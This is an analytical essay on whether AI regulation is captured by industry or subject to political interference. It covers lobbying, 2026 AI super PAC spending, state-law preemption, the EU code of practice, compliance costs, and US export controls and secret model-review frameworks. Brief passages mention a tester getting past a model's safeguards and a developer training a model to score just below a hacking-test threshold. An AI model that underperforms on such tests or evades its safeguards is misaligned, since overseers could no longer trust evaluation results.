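The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington grew by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. "Industry" here includes many more companies than the handful developing frontier AI, and the figures don't show what the lobbyists wanted or whether they got it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

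Since then, AI money has moved into elections. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they act independently of the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders (Koltai 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given $40 million to its non-profit arm. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go toward elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy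 the Midterms*), though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own. The non-profit has passed more than $24 million to super PACs and does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check who paid for what. Even a gift restricted to educating the public can free other money for campaigns.

The two sides fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore did not give Leading the Future an ally.

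In November the industry lost the close race on which it had spent the most. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", beat her by more than four points. Public First also had mixed results. It spent about $857,000 supporting a Republican in Florida who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, but a Republican congressman it opposed in Colorado lost his seat.

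Win rates are a poor guide to political influence. The cryptocurrency industry's main network boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general election money into safe seats.

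The losses are hard to interpret as well. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Voters were also unsympathetic to the industry, and on the same day rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The advertisements often did not mention AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future had funded one that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for having fought MAGA. A candidate who wins with such help has no mandate on AI policy, though he may well feel indebted to his backers.

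The committees' money may have the most influence in races where they don't spend it. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one of their major aims is to send a message to other candidates who are thinking of taking a position on AI. A legislator might quietly drop a bill after watching the Bores campaign, and election results wouldn't show it. The committees would then be acting as the determined opponent Stigler described, but this effect is very difficult to measure. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

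Intent is usually the hardest part of a capture claim to prove, but here it is almost a matter of public record because the networks announce what they want. There is not yet a policy change that their spending plausibly caused, and the industry is funding both sides. The spending can still do harm, because two groups of AI investors and executives can together crowd out everyone else's concerns, but so far it is evidence of attempted influence, not of capture.

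### The campaign to override state laws

Congress has left much of the early lawmaking on AI to the states, and the political network Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz figures as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. An article that Rep. Lieu's office republished points out that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, both accept some safeguards and overlap on protecting children online.

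There are reasonable arguments for one national rule. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, and a company that had to satisfy fifty legislatures might spend its effort on paperwork instead of safety. The federal government also has better access than any state to classified information about threats. These arguments justify replacing state laws with a federal law that does the same job, but not removing state laws on the promise of a later replacement, which would leave companies with fewer duties and no guarantee that new ones would follow.

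The campaign has had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed the kind of law Leading the Future wants. President Trump did sign an executive order against state AI laws. Birhane and colleagues call it a ban, but a president cannot repeal state laws by order, which is one reason the industry still wants an act of Congress.

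The order comes closest to a shift in policy toward the industry's position. If the state laws serve the public and the order discourages states from passing or enforcing them, this would be corrosive capture. The case is weakest on whether AI companies caused the order, since an administration that already disliked regulation and worried about competition with China might have done the same without their help. Capture is plausible but unproven here, as it is with the federal banking agencies and state mortgage laws.

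A 99 to 1 vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls Congress, but it shows only that the industry could not win an open vote. A provision weakening state laws might have a better chance in a long and otherwise popular bill, and its effect would depend on details that few voters would read.

### The European code of practice

European rules offer a better test because the law already exists. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how they can show that they comply.

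Companies had been lobbying well before the code. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing power threshold above which a model would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French minister who by then advised the French developer Mistral and held shares in it, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

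Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, in consultation with close to a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. The companies that provide the models also had their own workshops with the drafters, while the people whom a model might harm had no equivalent. The Commission explained that the providers were the code's main addressees, but any regulated industry is the main addressee of its rules.

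Birhane and colleagues complain that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes a similar, earlier case in Europe. The European Commission's expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines in favour of what industry representatives considered a positive vision.

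Of the cases here, the code comes closest to meeting the test for capture. Carpenter's suggestion to look for the public interest in a statute works well here because the AI Act lists protecting fundamental rights among its purposes. Making those protections optional looks like a move away from that purpose, and the companies had unusual access while it happened. But this does not establish that their access caused the change. The drafters might have thought that other parts of the Act dealt with discrimination better, or that nobody yet knew how to measure such risks in a general-purpose model. An investigator would need the companies' comments on each draft and the drafters' reasons for each change to settle the question.

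The code's voluntary status may have mattered as much as the workshops. A company that can refuse to sign has leverage, and officials who want many signatures have a reason to give way, even if nobody makes a threat. If that is what happened, the companies got a weaker code without needing to mislead or befriend anyone. It would still be only weak capture if Europeans are better off with the code than without it.

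### The need for industry knowledge

Companies and many of their critics agree that a regulator has to learn from the people who build the technology. Rules written in ignorance can be useless or harmful, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to testify. The witnesses offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. A legislator without expertise would have had trouble telling the two apart.

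It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether policymakers have learned something or been captured. The same staffer observed that congressional offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Their experts may have absorbed the industry's outlook, especially where companies help to fund their posts, or they may have recognised that some proposals would not work.

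Von Knebel compares several ways for regulators to gain expertise and finds a risk in each. Borrowing staff from companies builds skill but may bring divided loyalties. Some research suggests that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which would give ambitious regulators a reason to be strict, but other evidence shows that commissioners who later joined the industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office. Expert panels are cheap and quick to set up, but companies can dominate them. Letting companies try out products under supervision gives officials direct experience, but it takes a lot of staff time and may favour the firms that take part. He concludes that outside help is dangerous when it replaces a regulator's own expertise, and that underfunded regulators are the most likely to let this happen.

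The need for knowledge therefore justifies listening to companies, but not relying on them for what others can supply. Tran and colleagues' study suggests that others can supply a good deal. Universities and civil society groups already give American agencies more published research than businesses do. Some regulators also pay for evidence from outside the industry. Canada's energy regulator, for example, funds non-profit groups and individuals outside the industry to prepare evidence for its hearings.

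Regulators depend on AI companies for information that universities cannot supply, such as test results for unreleased models and what the companies' engineers have recently observed. A legal right to inspect models and internal records would reduce that dependence more than a ban on meeting lobbyists would.

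## Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI companies would obtain weak rules or none. Many critics of the companies suspect the reverse: that the largest ones want strict rules, because strict rules would keep out competitors. This is capture as Stigler described it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The leading AI companies ask for regulation.
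2. Complying with it costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.
3. Companies ask for what profits them.
4. The rules would therefore mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

Versions of the argument that safety rules protect the largest companies go back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also said that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source developers, but this did little to reassure critics, because OpenAI led the market and licensing looked like a way to protect its lead. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture the regulation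 of their industry.

The argument returned in September 2026. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards on 21 September (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Amodei wanted the major companies to slow down together and to let outside evaluators work in their offices to prove it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, replied that if the companies insisted on their own framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson agreed with Sacks in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), in The Alpena News. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought the term too kind, because big business had created the rules and had no need to capture them.

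On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but also called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed. Distrust of the companies' motives can therefore lead people to want either no rules or rules written by somebody else.

### What the companies asked for

By July 2026, according to Axios's summary of their plans, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, the United States to set the terms, and the rules to cover only the few models capable of catastrophic harm. They disagreed about how much power the tester should have, and their companies' lobbying differs even more.

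Anthropic's lobbying fits its public position fairly well. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse releases. The company had already supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. Its record on SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, is less clear. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Amodei still says he has mixed feelings about it.

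OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to avoid a "high risk" label for general-purpose models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In June 2026 the company proposed mandatory testing, but by a body that could not block a release, and it wanted federal law to displace state laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that OpenAI gave far more detail on displacing state laws than on the measurements and institutions that would replace them.

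In his July article for the Financial Times, Altman went further and proposed an international forum that could govern the companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) pointed out that enforcement would be hard, because inspectors cannot inspect a training run the way they can an aircraft.

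Hassabis suggested voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory. Google, his employer, had opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 urged the federal government to override state laws on frontier AI.

The leading companies ask for regulation, but OpenAI and Google have often resisted the specific rules that legislators proposed. Their lobbying suggests that they want light, uniform rules more than expensive ones that would put smaller rivals out of business. The regulatory capture argument fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic has campaigned for strict laws.

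### Who bears the cost of compliance

Erickson calls audits a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot. The arithmetic is simple if the cost really is fixed:

burden = yearly cost of compliance ÷ yearly revenue

Suppose a safety rule requires tests, audits and reports that cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent, a share 200 times as large, which could easily put it out of business.

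The cost also depends on how well legislators write the rule. Amodei says that under Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Anthropic can absorb this waste, but a small developer might not be able to.

Most current proposals, however, exempt small developers. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) would cover a company only if it trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company with $100 million in revenue would normally pay nothing. The $20 million cost would be at most 4 per cent of revenue for a company that qualifies through its revenue, and at most 2 per cent of the research budget for a startup with no revenue that qualifies through its research spending.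 The exemption turns the disadvantage for companies below the thresholds into an advantage, since their largest rivals have to pay a cost that they do not.

The difficulty then falls on companies about to cross the threshold. A developer that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit would earn $49 million on revenue of $490 million. Just above $500 million, it would owe the extra $20 million and would need $690 million in revenue to earn $49 million again. Some companies might prefer to stay small or sell themselves to an incumbent. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup enters the frontier, and notes that its effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Charging covered companies 0.1 per cent of revenue would largely solve this. The company with $20 billion in revenue would still pay $20 million, while one with $600 million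 would pay $600,000.

Waiting for approval may cost a company more than the audits. A startup that spends $1.2 billion a year could lose up to $100 million if it had to wait a month, because it would keep paying for staff and computers with nothing new to sell. An established company can sell its existing models in the meantime. Testing models early in development would reduce the established company's advantage.

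Anthropic's head of state and local government relations told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones could, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. Both points seem fair. The rules would cover some newcomers, but the cost of computing power is a much bigger barrier for them than the cost of an audit.

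Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold. In July 2025 it suggested about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. It later proposed $500 million, the same figure as in California's SB 53. A company trying to burden small rivals would have had reason to keep the threshold low.

An exemption may not last, though. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold based on the model will gradually reach smaller firms, because models at today's frontier will soon be ordinary. Regular revision could prevent that, and Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria every year. But Khan points out that a body that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, usually an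 incumbent.

Exempting companies by size can also make AI less safe, because a small team might find a cheap way to build a dangerous model. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis therefore proposes defining frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests and exempting all other models. This would cover the small team's dangerous model, but it would also subject a small company to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Legislators have to weigh the risk of missing a dangerous model against the risk of protecting large companies from competition. They could reduce the second risk by paying for small companies' tests.

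### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. Some safety rules that are merely expensive for other companies may be impossible for these developers to follow. Ball explains that they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because someone with the weights can often remove the safeguards with little computing power. They also could not obey an order to restrict access to a model already in circulation, one of the remedies Anthropic would allow in extreme cases.

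Meta is too large to benefit from an exemption for small companies. Erickson names it as the competitor most exposed to federal approval and says its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leading companies alone paused for that long, Meta could catch up, but they would keep their lead if the government slowed every company equally.

The argument that safety rules protect incumbents is strongest for open models, because a rule that never mentions them could still shut them out while leaving closed rivals on the market. But if their developers cannot comply because they cannot recall a released model, that may also be a good reason for the rule. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be more dangerous to release if nobody could recall it. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added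 risk, but that this could change.

Whether safety rules protect the largest companies depends largely on what the rules require. If regulators require every developer to monitor its users, they exclude open models whatever those models can do. If they instead test what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, an open developer could pass by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A company that supported the stricter monitoring requirement without explaining why the test was inadequate would deserve some suspicion.

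### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard account of such alliances in 1983. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers could support them quietly without having to cooperate with the Baptists.

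The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had drawn the same comparison in June 2023, casting chief executives who wanted protection from startups as the bootleggers. The roles are less distinct in AI than in Yandle's story. Amodei can sincerely fear his company's technology and also profit from a rule about it. Erickson adds that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. That is a conflict of interest, although both had funded such work for years before Anthropic existed.

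Yandle's story explains how a law can win support, but not whether the law is good. Whether closing bars on Sunday reduces drunkenness does not depend on what bootleggers earn. A test that stops a dangerous release protects the public even if the company that lobbied for it wanted only to slow down a rival. The premise that companies ask for what profits them is therefore less important than it looks. It is also too vague, since a company might profit from avoiding fifty sets of state laws, or from forcing other large companies to pay for tests it already runs, without gaining anything from excluding startups.

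Companies' self-interest is more likely to show in the details of their proposals. OpenAI's plan limits "safety" to catastrophic risks. It omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, which are the subject of most rules that impose continuing costs on AI products. Khan considers this narrow definition defensible, because it covers the worst potential harms, but also convenient for the companies.

Erickson suspects that Amodei left liability out of his September essay because damages, unlike audits, grow with what a product does. The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that companies will point to government approval when something goes wrong. But Anthropic had already written in June that complying with federal rules should not create immunity or a presumption against liability under state law, a position that a company seeking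 a shield would be unlikely to volunteer. The Patriot Post also points out that a company can simply decline to release a model it thinks too dangerous. That is true, but a company that declines alone leaves the market to less careful rivals, which is a reason for a rule that binds everyone.

### Capture as a charge against regulation

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, he points to the technology's complexity, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few firms, and finds existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate. The high stakes help explain the risk of capture because a frightened public may accept a rule without asking who gains from it.

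Metcalf's argument is a good reason for caution in designing the rules, but it doesn't show that anyone has captured them yet. The conditions Metcalf describes also help companies that want to avoid regulation. A few rich firms with rare knowledge can use that knowledge to persuade legislators that a rule would never work. That would be corrosive capture, and warning against Metcalf's kind of capture does nothing to prevent it.

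Accusations of capture can even help to bring about corrosive capture. A company that opposes a safety law may find it easier to say that the law would hand the industry to OpenAI and Anthropic than to say that it would cost the company money. LeCun worked for a company that published open models. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and later helped to fund Leading the Future. Yackee's study of the FDA found the same habit of alleging capture among organisations that had failed to get what they wanted.

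None of this makes the charge false. If a motive cannot discredit a rule, it cannot discredit an objection to it either. Some critics also have interests on both sides. Joe Lonsdale said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic but still warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). The charge becomes unreasonable when people treat a company's support for any law as proof against that law. Companies could then defeat a rule by opposing it, and their support would also count against it.

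### Evidence that could decide between them

The best evidence of why a company supports safety rules would be its response to amendments that permanently exempted smaller developers or funded their tests through a levy on the largest companies. A company that wanted protection from competition would lose much of its interest in the bill, but one that worried about catastrophe should still support it. Anthropic's willingness to raise its revenue threshold suggests that it worries about catastrophe, though nobody has yet asked it to pay for a competitor's audits.

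A company's private requests to legislators matter more than its essays. If legislators published the changes that each company sought to a bill, outsiders could see whether it had tried to weaken the rules that would constrain it most, such as liability or a regulator's power to block its models. They could also check whether its views had changed along with its interests. Altman called for governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, which suggests that his concern was sincere. By May 2025, when he had a leading product to sell, he was warning against requiring government approval. That change is much easier to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation than as an attempt to shut out startups.

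SB 53 is already in force and will provide some evidence of its effects. If developers cluster just below $500 million in revenue, or sell themselves to larger companies as they approach it, the law is probably discouraging competition. If its reports reveal dangers that companies then fix, it is doing some good, and the public may be better off even with fewer competitors. But there are so few companies at the frontier that one failure or merger could skew this evidence, and the cost of computing power would keep most newcomers out under any law.

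## Political interference in AI oversight

Politicians may still control an overseer that AI companies cannot influence. Political interference occurs when office-holders use oversight powers for purposes other than those the law sets, such as rewarding allies or punishing opponents. It is easy to confuse with political direction, which is legitimate because elected governments are supposed to decide how much risk the public should bear.

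Suppose a law lets a commissioner hold back any AI model that can break into a hospital's network. If the president tells her to check the most widely used models first, that is direction. If an aide tells her to hold back a model because the company's chief executive criticised the president, that is interference. The aide would presumably talk about hospitals too, and outsiders would see only a delayed release. Since they cannot see motives, they have to look at how officials made the decision:

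1. Is there a legal basis? Officials should be able to name a law that gives them the power they are using.
2. Do officials treat like cases alike? Two models with the same abilities should face the same restrictions, whoever made them.
3. Do officials publish their reasons, at least in summary where the details must stay secret?
4. Can the company, or anyone else whom the decision harms, appeal to somebody independent?

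Honest officials in a hurry also skip procedures, so a bad answer does not prove interference. Interference is still possible when the answers are good, because a hostile government can write a neutral-looking rule that only one company breaks. But if every answer is bad, nobody can tell an honest decision from a vindictive one, and people will distrust even the right decisions.

### The June executive order

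On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order addresses a real problem, since a model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. It makes sense to let hospitals and banks use such a model first to repair their systems. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the models next. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of hacking ability.

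A president needs little legal authority to ask for voluntary help, and the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order cites no statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme that lacked one.

The order does less well on equal treatment. It does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access may last. The 30 days come before release to the partners, not to the public, so a model could in principle stay with the partners indefinitely. Just Security's article warns that such discretion lets a government reward allies and punish adversaries. One law firm was already advising companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, although this is standard in executive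 orders.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, took a more favorable view. She thought the order provided the framework for a workable system and that its main failing was to leave participation voluntary. Making it compulsory would better protect the public from dangerous models, but it would also increase the risk posed by the missing definitions.

### The order against Anthropic

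At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the government for records (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). The US government had never used export controls in this way before.

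The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had previously used one to block sales of advanced chips to China. Whether it can apply to a chatbot depends on whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say that answering a question releases the model. A user never sees the model's weights, and the department had explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet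 it covered foreigners from every country.

The order's legal basis was arguable but weak. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible, partly because instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

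The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them.

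The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and supplier of its computing power. Amazon had little to gain from inventing a complaint, which makes it more likely that officials were responding to a real concern, but the flaw may still have been minor. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every model will have vulnerabilities that need repair.

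The order looks worst on equal treatment. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government withdrew one company's model and left a comparable one on sale. It reportedly had no plans to restrict the others. Earlier in the year it had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an attempt that Rozenshtein calls legally dubious, and the company was still fighting in court against its exclusion from Pentagon work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that the decision was purely about security.

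Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was acting for safety or to crush a company it disliked. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepted that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern, but said it might also be misguided or disproportionate. The government gave outsiders too little information to decide between these possibilities. Its letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later, and it did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

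The ban was also hard to appeal, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers, and Legion LegalTech brought such a case on 23 June. The department first let an undisclosed set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The quick reversal could mean that officials resolved a real danger in 18 days or that they found the ban too embarrassing to keep.

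A few days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models, and for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The episode supports both requests. The government needed a way to act quickly if the flaw was as serious as Sacks believed, and Anthropic needed someone independent to confirm it if the flaw was as trivial as the company claimed.

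### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI complied, but objected to making such vetting the long-term norm.

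Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 case settled whether the government had singled Anthropic out. The case weakens the theory that the June order was mere revenge, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. But OpenAI limited a product it had not yet launched, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were already using. The government also issued no public order to OpenAI, so it gave no reasons that anyone could examine, and OpenAI and its customers had no formal decision to appeal.

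In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was taking over the choice of early users for Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The companies had previously chosen these users themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases.

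In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Critics with quite different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, had described the executive order the same way by late June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

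The description is fair if a developer that refuses a request can expect an order. Sacks himself says this happened to Anthropic. OpenAI made its decision two weeks later, and any sensible company in its position would have treated a request as almost a command. In an ordinary licensing system, though, applicants can read the standard they have to meet, as a drug company can when it has to show that its product is safe and works. A frontier AI developer has to guess what will satisfy officials or ask them privately, which favours companies with good connections.

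### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This might be because the framework reportedly does not cover open models. But their developers also have an interest in knowing where its coverage ends, and a startup that hopes to reach the frontier cannot plan for rules it has never seen. Secrecy can thus give the largest companies an advantage even if they never asked for it. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called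 for the framework's publication.

Protect Democracy requested the framework's text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages that month, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release any of a further 30 records, totalling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). They include the seven-page framework itself. The government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the records in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

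The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. It has good reason to keep some details secret. A company that knew the exact hacking test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what worries the NSA. But the executive order required officials to classify only the test. It is also hard to see why a document officials have shown to companies should count as an internal deliberation. The government says it cannot separate out any part that would be safe to release, which is surprising for rules about matters like deadlines and the choice of partners.

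Secrecy makes the other questions about interference harder to answer. Conner lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. If officials delayed one company's model by a month and let a similar one through without delay, nobody outside the process could show that the officials had broken their own rules.

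### The cryptography request

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA.

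*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some widely used encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and they announced no pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, according to the headline *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

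The case for the request is much stronger than the case for the order against Anthropic. The companies themselves reported the danger, the NSA approached at least two rivals, and a request needs no special legal authority. The NSA also breaks codes and might want to keep a new weakness secret, which is a reason for suspicion. But in the same week it publicly urged organisations to move to stronger encryption, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to exploit the old kind.

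VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime, though he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. If he is right, the government has been blocking models while the president publicly asked companies to police themselves. Nobody has published a list of these models or the reasons for rejecting them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sound.

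### The trouble at CAISI

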